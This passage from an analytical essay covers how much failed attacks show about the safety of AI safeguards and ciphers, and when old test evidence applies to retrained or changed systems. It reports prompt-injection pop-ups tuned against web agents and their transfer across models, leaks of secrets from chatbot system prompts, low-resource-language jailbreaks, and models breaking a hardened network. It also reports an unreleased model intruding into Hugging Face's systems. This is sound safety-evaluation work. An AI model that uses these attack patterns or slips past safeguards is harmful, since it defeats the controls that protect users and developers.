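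The test provided little evidence about whether the problems that remained unsolved have solutions. If a three-hour attempt has a 9% chance of finding a solution that exists, one failure raises confidence that no solution exists from 50% to about 52%. P versus NP was among the unsolved problems, and Aaronson assumes that it was attempted. However, a failed attempt to prove that P and NP differ isn't an attack on any cipher. A determined but unsuccessful search for a fast algorithm would be the relevant evidence for cryptography.

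The release contained nothing on cryptography. Aaronson calls this omission extremely conspicuous and says that, according to his sources, AI companies had begun discreetly checking whether their newest models could break important cryptographic schemes. A company might leave cryptography out because it had not tried to break any schemes, because it had tried and failed, or because it had succeeded and was warning the affected people first. The omission was therefore no evidence that ciphers had withstood attack.

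On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to stronger encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that put existing systems at risk. The agency did not name the companies or the algorithms. Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the newest standards, but that attack needs far more computing power than older attacks that were already impractical. A US official said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times).

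It is hard to know how worried to be about the undisclosed findings. They could be minor, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* cites a joint statement in which the NSA and two other government bodies play down the short-term danger AI progress poses to encryption in general. But in 2026 new attackers broke HAWK's smallest version and solved McEliece puzzles rated far beyond earlier records, so outsiders should no longer treat silence about a scheme as a sign that AI models have attacked it and failed.

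### A network that one model could not break

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no intentional way in. AISI expected it to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An earlier, much weaker network lasted until April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts by AISI's count.

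OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it attacked Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Its 11 successes put its true success rate above about 76% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three for failures.

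The attack also became faster and cheaper. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

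The test was easier than a real intrusion because AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The comparison between the models is more reliable. Sol probably had the same head start, and if so, the setup error can't explain why it failed and the others succeeded.

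An owner who had tested this network only with Sol would have seen every attack fail. Another hundred runs would probably have made the network look more secure without bringing the owner closer to finding the weakness. Sol had the same limitations on every run, so each extra failure added little new evidence.

Similarly, in February AISI (2026) announced an automated technique that broke an AI safeguard that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

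A stronger attacker doesn't break everything, though. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the same two OpenAI models on real software and hardware. Success on the hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and on the easy ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, so there is now better evidence that those targets are secure than there was before GPT-6 Astra attacked them.

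### Are AI attackers independent of one another?

A developer can now run 1,000 copies of an AI attacker against one safeguard. If the copies were independent, they would be very likely to find a flaw even if each had only a small chance of success. But they all come from the same training. Randomness makes them try somewhat different things, and in the search that broke HAWK, one copy made an idea work that another had dismissed. Still, randomness probably can't give them knowledge or habits that the model lacks altogether.

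In July 2026, two groups using the same model reached the same cryptographic proof within hours of each other. The timing is weak evidence that their efforts weren't independent, because both groups may have started when the model or the question became available. The matching proofs are stronger evidence. If the model produced most of the proof, the two groups were closer to one attacker trying twice than to two separate attackers, because both might well have missed the proof if the model had failed to find it.

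Models from different companies can also reach the same results. Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and one of its internal models had found the main algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement. In August, thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had each proved that nonsofic groups exist, settling an old question in algebra. Both did so only after OpenAI's Astra had solved it.

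The August case also shows that the lack of a successful attack can mean that nobody tried. Sol and Fable could apparently have solved the problem before Astra did, but nobody had asked them to, so the lack of a proof from either model was no evidence that they couldn't solve it. The people who later tried the models on the problem also knew that a solution existed, which may have made them more patient.

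Two good models will both solve the easier problems even if they are very different, so shared successes don't prove that they have the same blind spots. A fairer test would give both models the same long list of problems. If each solved 9% of 4,000 problems and their successes were independent, both would solve about 32 of the same problems. An overlap of 300 would show that the same problems are easy or hard for both. A tester would then learn much less from the second model's failure, whatever the reason for the overlap.

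A human red team is not the ideal, because human experts are not independent either. They read the same textbooks, attend the same conferences and learn the same reasons why an approach won't work. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without speaking to one another. But 1,000 people differ in their education, jobs and interests, which makes them more varied than 1,000 copies of a model that differ mainly by chance. There are also few leading model families, so a common gap in their training could affect most of the AI attackers in use.

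People and models together may cover more than either alone. Mythos Preview found flaws that decades of human review had missed, and people in the prompt-injection competition beat scenarios that an automated search could not. A developer with money for more testing will therefore often learn more by adding the kind of attacker it has used least.

The same reasoning applies to cross-checking by different models. Suppose three model families each have a 20% chance of being blind to a given flaw, and each runs enough times to find anything outside its blind spot. If their blind spots are independent, all three miss the flaw with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, and confidence rises from 50% to 99%. If all three have the same blind spot, confidence rises only to 83%. If half of each family's 20% comes from a cause common to all three, it rises to about 91%. Cross-checking is still worth doing in the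 last case, but adding more models of the same general type could never raise confidence above 91%.

Testers could estimate how much attackers' blind spots overlap by planting known flaws in copies of a system and recording which ones each attacker misses. Two attackers who each miss 20 of 100 flaws would share about four misses if their misses were independent. If they miss the same 20, the second attacker adds almost nothing. This method would probably underestimate the overlap, since testers can only plant kinds of flaws they have thought of.

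Programmers face a similar question. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and that people have started experimenting with this. Twenty-seven versions written by one model could easily share more mistakes than 27 versions written by different students.

### How old evidence should count

A failed attack becomes weaker evidence that a safety measure works as attackers improve, so its date matters mainly as a clue to how good the attackers were. AISI measures models' hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate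 of every eight months three months earlier.

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. A tester might use this rate to discount old results. If attackers are now six times as fast, surviving 100 hours of attack a year ago is equivalent to surviving roughly 17 hours today. This is only a rule of thumb, because task length is not the same as speed or detection power. It also assumes gradual progress. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at Zero Energy in all 11 of its finished runs, which no discount on Sol's failures there would have predicted.

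Old failed attacks are still evidence that a safety measure lacks the flaws those attackers could have found, and a weak attacker today will probably fail where a similar one failed last year. But those failures no longer support a claim about how long the best current attacker would need to break the measure.

The record of a failed attack should list the attackers, the hours they spent, the date, the exact version of any AI model they used, and the computing budget. The budget matters because AISI has found that a model appears more or less capable depending on how much computing it is allowed to use. Without these details, "no universal jailbreak found" could describe either an afternoon with last year's model or a month with the newest one.

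The clearest reason to test again is that a new attacker has defeated something that earlier attackers could not. Developers could keep a few hard targets and try each new model on them, much as AISI used Zero Energy. If the new model does no better than the old one, developers can keep relying on the earlier evidence for a while. If it breaks a previously unbroken target, the developer should use that model to retest its most important safeguards, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm. A new kind of published attack technique or a steep fall in the cost of an attack should also prompt retesting.

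The NCSC reached a similar conclusion after the Zero Energy result. Peter Haigh, its deputy technology chief, writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." Engadget reports that the agency advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The rule is blunt, but it is easy to follow, and few organisations can measure how much their likely attackers have improved.

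Developers may have only a few months to retest their safeguards after a more capable closed model is released. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Developers who test their safeguards with a new closed model can use that time to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model. They may have less time, since some criminals will get past the closed model's own safeguards.

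When a safeguard survives a stronger attacker, confidence in it should rise. In the earlier case, 100 attackers with a 20% shared blind spot had failed, and confidence stood at 83%. If a new model had a 70% chance of finding any flaw they had missed, its failure would raise confidence to 94%, but only if it had made a serious attempt. The first runs against AES, in which the model assumed there was nothing to find, would have justified almost no increase.

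Retesting helps less with encryption, because some of the damage can't be repaired. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means. A developer can patch a safeguard when a better attacker appears, but nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an adversary took years ago. A hospital that must keep records secret for 30 years therefore needs evidence that its encryption will withstand the attackers of 2056, but all the failed attacks so far came from weaker attackers.

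## When evidence carries over to an untested variant

AI systems change over time, as do the attackers who test them. A developer may test a model in March, retrain it in April and connect it to people's email in May. People then use a variant, a system related to a tested one but not itself tested. Nobody can repeat every test after every change, so someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

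### When a proof links two systems

The best reason to carry evidence over is a reduction, which is a proof that any method of breaking system B would also break system A. If people have attacked A for 20 years and failed, their failures are also evidence that B is secure, because a break of B would have given them a break of A. Failed attacks on B are much weaker evidence that A is secure, because A may have a weakness that B lacks.

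Learning with errors (LWE), a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005, is a good example. Much of the new quantum-resistant cryptography depends on versions of it. Someone chooses a secret list of n numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, school algebra would recover the secret, but each step of the algebra makes the errors larger, until they hide the answer.

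Plain LWE takes up a lot of space. With 1,024 unknowns, a square set of equations has about a million coefficients. The ring version generates all of them from one row of 1,024 numbers by repeatedly shifting the row along and moving the number at the end back to the start with its sign flipped. The module version is a compromise that builds the equations from several smaller shifted blocks. With a four-by-four grid of blocks, it needs 4,096 numbers.

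An attacker who can solve plain LWE can also solve the ring version by keeping only one equation from each shifted block, which leaves ordinary LWE equations with unrelated coefficients. This takes many blocks, and real schemes provide only a few, but the known attacks on plain LWE work on the shifted equations anyway. Failed attacks on the ring version are therefore evidence that plain LWE is hard to solve. But because plain LWE has no shifting pattern, failed attacks on it are no evidence against an attack that exploits that pattern.

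Encryption based on plain LWE, the better-supported problem, requires larger keys. FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE, has a public key of 15,632 bytes at its middle security level. The equivalent key is 1,184 bytes in ML-KEM, the main new US standard, which uses the module version of LWE.

A valid reduction can guarantee very little. Suppose it turns an attack on B into an attack on A that takes 2^40 times as long. If the best attack on A takes 2^128 steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking B takes at least 2^88 steps. Regev proved that solving LWE would also solve certain older lattice problems on a quantum computer, but the proof's guarantee is so weak that designers choose key sizes based on the best known attacks instead.

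The choice of parameters can weaken a guarantee too. Anyone who could break the largest version of ML-KEM's module problem could also solve a ring problem with 256 unknowns, but this provides little assurance because 256 unknowns are far too few for security.

A reduction can also lose its value when someone refutes the assumption it rests on. Computer scientists believed that deciding whether any three of n points lie on a straight line needed about n² steps. They based this on the 3SUM hypothesis, one of the hypotheses that AI models refuted in October. If you turn each number x in a 3SUM list into the point (x, x³), three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a line, so a fast test for lines would solve 3SUM quickly.

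That proof is still correct, but 3SUM is now known not to need n² steps, so the proof no longer supports the claim that the line problem does. No one has shown that the claim is false, and the faster 3SUM method doesn't by itself give a faster test for lines, because most sets of points don't lie on that curve.

### Resemblance without a proof

Most variants resemble the tested version, but no reduction connects the two. For example, HAWK and Falcon are both lattice-based signature schemes, but the attack on HAWK does not carry over to Falcon. HAWK disguises an orderly lattice, and the attack helps to undo that disguise. Falcon has no orderly lattice underneath and depends instead on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a different kind of lattice.

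A month after SIKE was broken, Feisty Duck reported that CSIDH, another isogeny-based key exchange, was still safe, as were several isogeny-based signature schemes. The attack on SIKE needed the auxiliary points that its users published, and CSIDH doesn't publish any. However, CSIDH has extra structure that allows a faster quantum attack than the general isogeny problem does, and the years of failed attacks on SIKE never tested that structure.

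Rainbow, a signature scheme, was broken a few months before SIKE. Its designers had stacked an older scheme, called oil and vinegar, in layers to make it more efficient. The attack exploited the layers and did not break the single-layer original. Two decades of failed attacks on the original had been decent evidence about the parts Rainbow kept, but no evidence about the layering it added.

It helps to ask which feature made the earlier attacks fail, and whether the variant still has it. SnapGuard, the screenshot filter that stopped most fixed pop-up attacks on web agents, flags screenshots that look too visually simple or contain pushy phrases. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all its alarms came from the simplicity check. With agents that read a page's code, plain borders around the screenshots helped make most of the attack pages look simple enough to be flagged. A software update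 that cropped those borders could remove much of the protection, even if the filter and the model stayed the same.

### Attacks that move between AI models

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether attacks carry over to other models. They had tuned their pop-ups against agents running on an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and then showed the tuned pages, unchanged, to agents running on two other models behind the same defences. The table gives average attack success rates across those defences.

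| Agent | Qwen3-VL-8B (tuned against) | Gemma-4-12B | Muse-Glimmer-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the page's code | 96.6% | 84.1% | 94.7% |
| Sees only the screen | 98.3% | 92.2% | 83.9% |

An attacker could therefore prepare the pages on a model they control and use them against one they have never queried. The tuning's contribution is less clear, because the untuned pop-ups already fooled Qwen about 80% of the time and may have been persuasive enough to fool the other models too. Either way, all three models share a weakness, and a developer who learns that an attack works on a rival's model should immediately test it on their own.

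When an attack fails to transfer, the second model's developer learns much less. A pop-up offering a browser extension accounted for 69% of the failures on the two new models. Among screen-only agents, it succeeded 68.1% of the time on Gemma and 33.3% on Muse. Muse usually pressed a key instead of clicking the button, but it did not seem more suspicious than Gemma. An attacker who noticed the key-pressing could redesign the pop-up around it.

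A thousand attacks built for one model and tried on another are, at best, a fixed attack set. If they all depend on the same quirk of the first model, their failure on the second may count as only one failed attempt.

### Putting a weight on old evidence

If old attempts are partly relevant, a simple way to use them is to count each as a fraction of a fresh one. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1, n the number of old failed attempts, and m the number of fresh failed attempts on the variant. The old attempts contribute (1 − θ)^(wn) to the calculation instead of (1 − θ)^n, so the rule of three becomes:

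upper limit ≈ 3 / (wn + m)

With a weight of 0.1, 3,000 old failures count as 300 and support a limit of about 1%. Adding 600 new failures lowers the limit to about 0.33%. The table shows how much the limit depends on the weight.

| Weight | 3,000 old failures count as | Total with 600 fresh failures | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 300 | 900 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 2,100 | 0.14% |
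| 1 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 0.08% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 makes the system look four times as safe with no new tests. A developer who wants to launch soon has a reason to prefer 1, so someone with no stake in the launch should choose the weight before seeing the new results.

Records of earlier updates can help determine how much weight to give the old tests when judging a new variant. If testers attacked both the old and the new version at each update, the records show how often the first result predicted the second. Testers can also attack the new variant itself. Suppose the old tests put the attack success rate below 0.1%, and testers then break the variant three times in 600 attempts. If the rate were still below 0.1%, three or more breaks would happen only about 2% of the time, so the old tests should get little or no weight. Seeing no breaks in 600 attempts is weaker support for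 giving them a high weight, because there would be a 16% chance of that result even if the true rate had risen to 0.3%.

The weight given to the original tests also shrinks with each update. If each update multiplies that weight by 0.8, then after ten updates it is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and 3,000 attempts count as roughly 320. Because no single update looks like a reason to retest, developers should measure change from the last version that someone attacked rather than from the previous release.

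The biggest problem with using a weight is that it assumes evidence loses relevance gradually, when many changes either leave a safeguard intact or disable it. If there is a 10% chance that an update has accidentally let half of all attacks through, the expected success rate is at least 5%. A weight of 0.9 would put the limit at 0.11%, which doesn't account for this risk.

Testers need only a few attacks to find a severe failure. If half of all attacks succeeded, ten new, independent attacks would all fail only about once in 1,000 tries. Ten failed attacks therefore reduce a 10% initial probability of such a failure to about 1 in 9,000. Ruling out a smaller loss of protection takes more attacks, about 300 failed ones for a success rate of 1%.

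### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Safety engineers have studied a similar problem for nuclear plants, railways and medical devices, where a new system often replaces one with a long record. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how far that record supports confidence in the replacement. They look at the probability that a system fails when called upon, for example when a reactor needs an emergency shutdown.

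With their method, an engineer states a few beliefs instead of choosing a full prior, then calculates the worst result compatible with them. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system's expected failure probability is about 11%, because the 1% and 10% doubts add up and the stated beliefs allow the new system to fail on every demand if either doubt is justified.

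Testing the new system quickly reduces the worst case, to about 0.5% after ten failure-free tests and about 0.104% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the system passes, because the engineer never said that the old system might be better than that. To get below 0.1%, the engineer needs more detailed beliefs about the old system.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that even if an engineer is certain the new system is no worse than the old one, using the old system's probability distribution as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, although it seems cautious. In one of their examples, the old system's failure rate follows a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution and the new system passes 10,000 tests. Starting from the old distribution gives an expected failure rate of about 0.008%, while the worst case is 0.014%. After 100,000 tests, the worst case is about three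 times as high as the estimate from the old distribution.

A partial improvement can make a flaw harder to find. If the old system failed once in 100 demands, 10,000 tests of an equally bad replacement would almost certainly reveal the problem. A replacement that fails once in 4,200 demands is much better, but it has roughly a 9% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. Similarly, a patch that makes jailbreaks rarer can make a short red-teaming exercise more likely to miss them.

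In one of their examples, with 90% confidence in the improvement, it takes 100,000 failure-free tests to support a failure rate of 0.0114%, compared with about 40,400 under a standard method that ignores the old system. With complete confidence, the old record reduces the number of tests needed to support a stronger claim of 0.0026% from 175,000 to 100,000. The comparison is rough because the two methods measure slightly different things, but it suggests that a modest doubt about whether the new system is better can cancel the whole benefit of the old record, at least for someone who insists on the worst case.

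These calculations assume that demands are random, while attackers look for demands that make the system fail. The numbers therefore don't apply directly to AI safeguards, although the same trap exists there.

### Proven in use

Engineers sometimes argue that a component is safe because it has worked well for years, and call it "proven in use". The international standard IEC 61508 accepts this evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this may be too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old evidence becomes less relevant but still has some value.

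Some changes give good reason to keep the evidence from the old system. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop dangerous actions, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Adding an output filter to a chatbot is similar, provided the filter doesn't change what the model sees or does. In both cases, failed attacks on the old system deserve a weight near 1 as evidence about the new one. This argument doesn't apply when one filter replaces another, because the new filter may let through something the old one caught.

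Evidence about a change of surroundings can be misleading in a less obvious way. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has a clean record in one city and is about to move to another. At first, more clean miles in the first city reduce the number of test miles the car needs in the second, in some cases to zero. Past a certain point, however, further clean miles increase the number needed, without limit.

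This happens because the stated beliefs leave room for a car that is nearly perfect in the first city and unsafe in the second. Each further clean mile is more likely with such a car than with one that is merely good in both. The result assumes the worst case, and most people would rightly find it too pessimistic. But it shows that clean miles in one city can't give us a reason to think that whatever made the car safe there also works in the other. Similarly, a filter that has blocked every English attack might work well in other languages, or it might only match a long list of English phrases.

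Engineers reused Ariane 4's guidance unit in Ariane 5, and Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a case where people wrongly believed that the new environment was no harder than the old one. The first Ariane 5 reached a higher horizontal speed than Ariane 4 ever had, which produced a number too large for its guidance software to store, and the rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch.

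The assumptions matter as much here as the choice of w. Salako and colleagues show that similar-sounding beliefs about an improvement can lead to very different levels of confidence in the new system. They call it "unethical and dangerous" to pick whichever belief gives the most favourable answer. They would base the confidence on history, such as how often past fixes made a system worse, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified it.

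### What happens when part of an AI system changes

The web-agent tests by Zhang and colleagues allow an unusually clean comparison between two kinds of agent, which ran on the same model and differed mainly in how they saw and used a page. One defence adds four worked examples of careful reasoning to the agent's instructions. In 540 runs with each kind of agent, it cut the success rate of fixed attacks on the screen-only agent from 92.0% to 36.9%, but did not help the code-reading agent, where the rate went from 89.3% to 90.9%. A developer who tested the first agent and then gave the model access to page code would have lost the benefit. The difference was smaller under adaptive attacks, which succeeded 69.8% of the time against the screen-only agent and 95.2% against the code-reading agent.

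Removing a single layer of defence can matter as much. Deep and colleagues saw no leaks in 5,000 attacks when they combined all their defences, which puts the leak rate below about 0.06%. When they removed only the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, a rate of 0.46%, or nearly eight times the earlier limit.

However, none of those 23 leaks contained a secret. A secret would have scored at least 0.30 on the researchers' scale, and the worst leak scored 0.10, which corresponds to the chatbot's name or a few fragments of its instructions. The old evidence no longer supported the claim that nothing leaks, but the claim that no secrets leak still held after another 5,000 attacks. So whether evidence carries over also depends on what counts as a break.

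Moving the output filter to a different model should be safer than removing it, because the filter looks for word-for-word matches and works the same way whichever model wrote the text. But a more capable model might be better at encoding a secret when an attacker asks, and the filter would miss the encoded version.

Evidence is harder to carry over when protection depends on the model itself. Deep and colleagues gave three models the same secrets and no defence beyond their makers' own safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 each revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, which contained all three secrets. Each model was also its own attacker, so the test can't show whether Claude lasted longer because it was harder to fool or because it was a weaker attacker.

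A training method may carry over better than a trained model. The defence that He and colleagues built let through an average of 2.92% of adaptive attacks on one model and 3.75% on the other. They trained it separately for each model, so the result supports repeating the training on a third model and testing again. It isn't evidence that a protected model would keep the same protection after someone retrained it for another purpose.

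Retraining can also change how a filter handles inputs that the retraining wasn't meant to affect. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a filter called WARD on their pop-ups, its false alarms also rose on harmless pop-ups from a different collection. The original filter flagged none of them, but the retrained one flagged 45.6% with one kind of agent and 42.1% with the other. A test on the new attacks alone would have shown the improvement but not these false alarms.

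Earlier experiments found similar problems with refusal training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that further training on harmless examples can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. The same year, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% when an attacker could choose among several of those languages. These models are long out of date and the exact figures no longer apply, but the results are still a good reason to give old tests little weight after a model is retrained or starts serving people in a new language.

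### Rules on reuse and retesting

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from 2025 that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets developers reuse some evidence. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed. In outline, there are three conditions:

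- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

These conditions work best when a model is harmless because it isn't capable enough to help. If a smaller model has less biological knowledge than its predecessor, the old evidence should still apply. The conditions work less well when safety depends on a safeguard, because capability benchmarks don't measure resistance to attack. The third condition covers safeguards, but only differences that the developer knows about and expects to matter. Few people would have guessed that SnapGuard's alarms depended partly on the borders of a screenshot.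 A condition requiring a few hundred new attacks would reveal many such surprises with little effort.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 also ties its main trigger to capability. The company publishes a fresh risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Comparing the new model with all of them is sensible because it stops a series of small steps from escaping notice. But the policy gives no number for "significantly". A 2024 version called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements.

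Anthropic also promises to report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models, and may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. If it makes noteworthy changes to a safeguard between reports, it will generally disclose them in the next one. The public could therefore wait months to learn that the system in use differs from the one the last report described.

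In the policy, Anthropic promises classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that are "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Littlewood and colleagues analysed this kind of claim, that a new system is no worse than an old one. It would be easier to check if Anthropic kept the first classifiers running and had the same people attack both versions. Anthropic also commits to continuing red teaming and bug bounties, so it won't judge new versions by old tests alone.

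Google DeepMind's rules have moved in the same direction. Its first framework, in 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead calls for a further risk assessment when an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Judging whether a change is significant can work better than applying an arbitrary number, but that judgement is easier to skew than a fixed threshold when a launch is near.

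OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is usefully broader. Besides new models and unexpectedly large gains from small updates, it covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes mean the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. That wording could cover an agent that gains access to page code. However, someone at OpenAI still has to judge that the old report no longer applies, often before anyone has run the test that would show this.

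The framework also requires OpenAI to reduce the risks of a highly capable model "sufficiently" before release. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that it's unclear how much assurance about the safeguards is enough. Without a standard for the first test, it is hard to say when that test is still sufficient for an untested variant.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a new version of its safety rules in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing rules when it rated Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking ability.

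The practices in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) fit the evidence better than the older triggers do. OpenAI says it evaluates both the model and its safeguards when a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. Each move changes who can use the model and what it can reach, even if the model stays the same. The company also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from the closed environments where it trains new ones. This keeps the evidence current as the attackers improve, though the published description gives no success rates or number of attempts.

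None of these rules clearly requires fresh attacks after every change that could affect a safeguard. Removing Deep and colleagues' output filter would not have raised the model's score on any capability test, and neither would cropping SnapGuard's screenshots. A better trigger would be any change to the model, its safeguards, its tools or the form of its inputs. The developer could start with ten varied attacks to catch a safeguard that has stopped working, then run a few hundred more before release. If any attack succeeded that the old version had resisted, the developer would stop relying on the old results and run the full test again.
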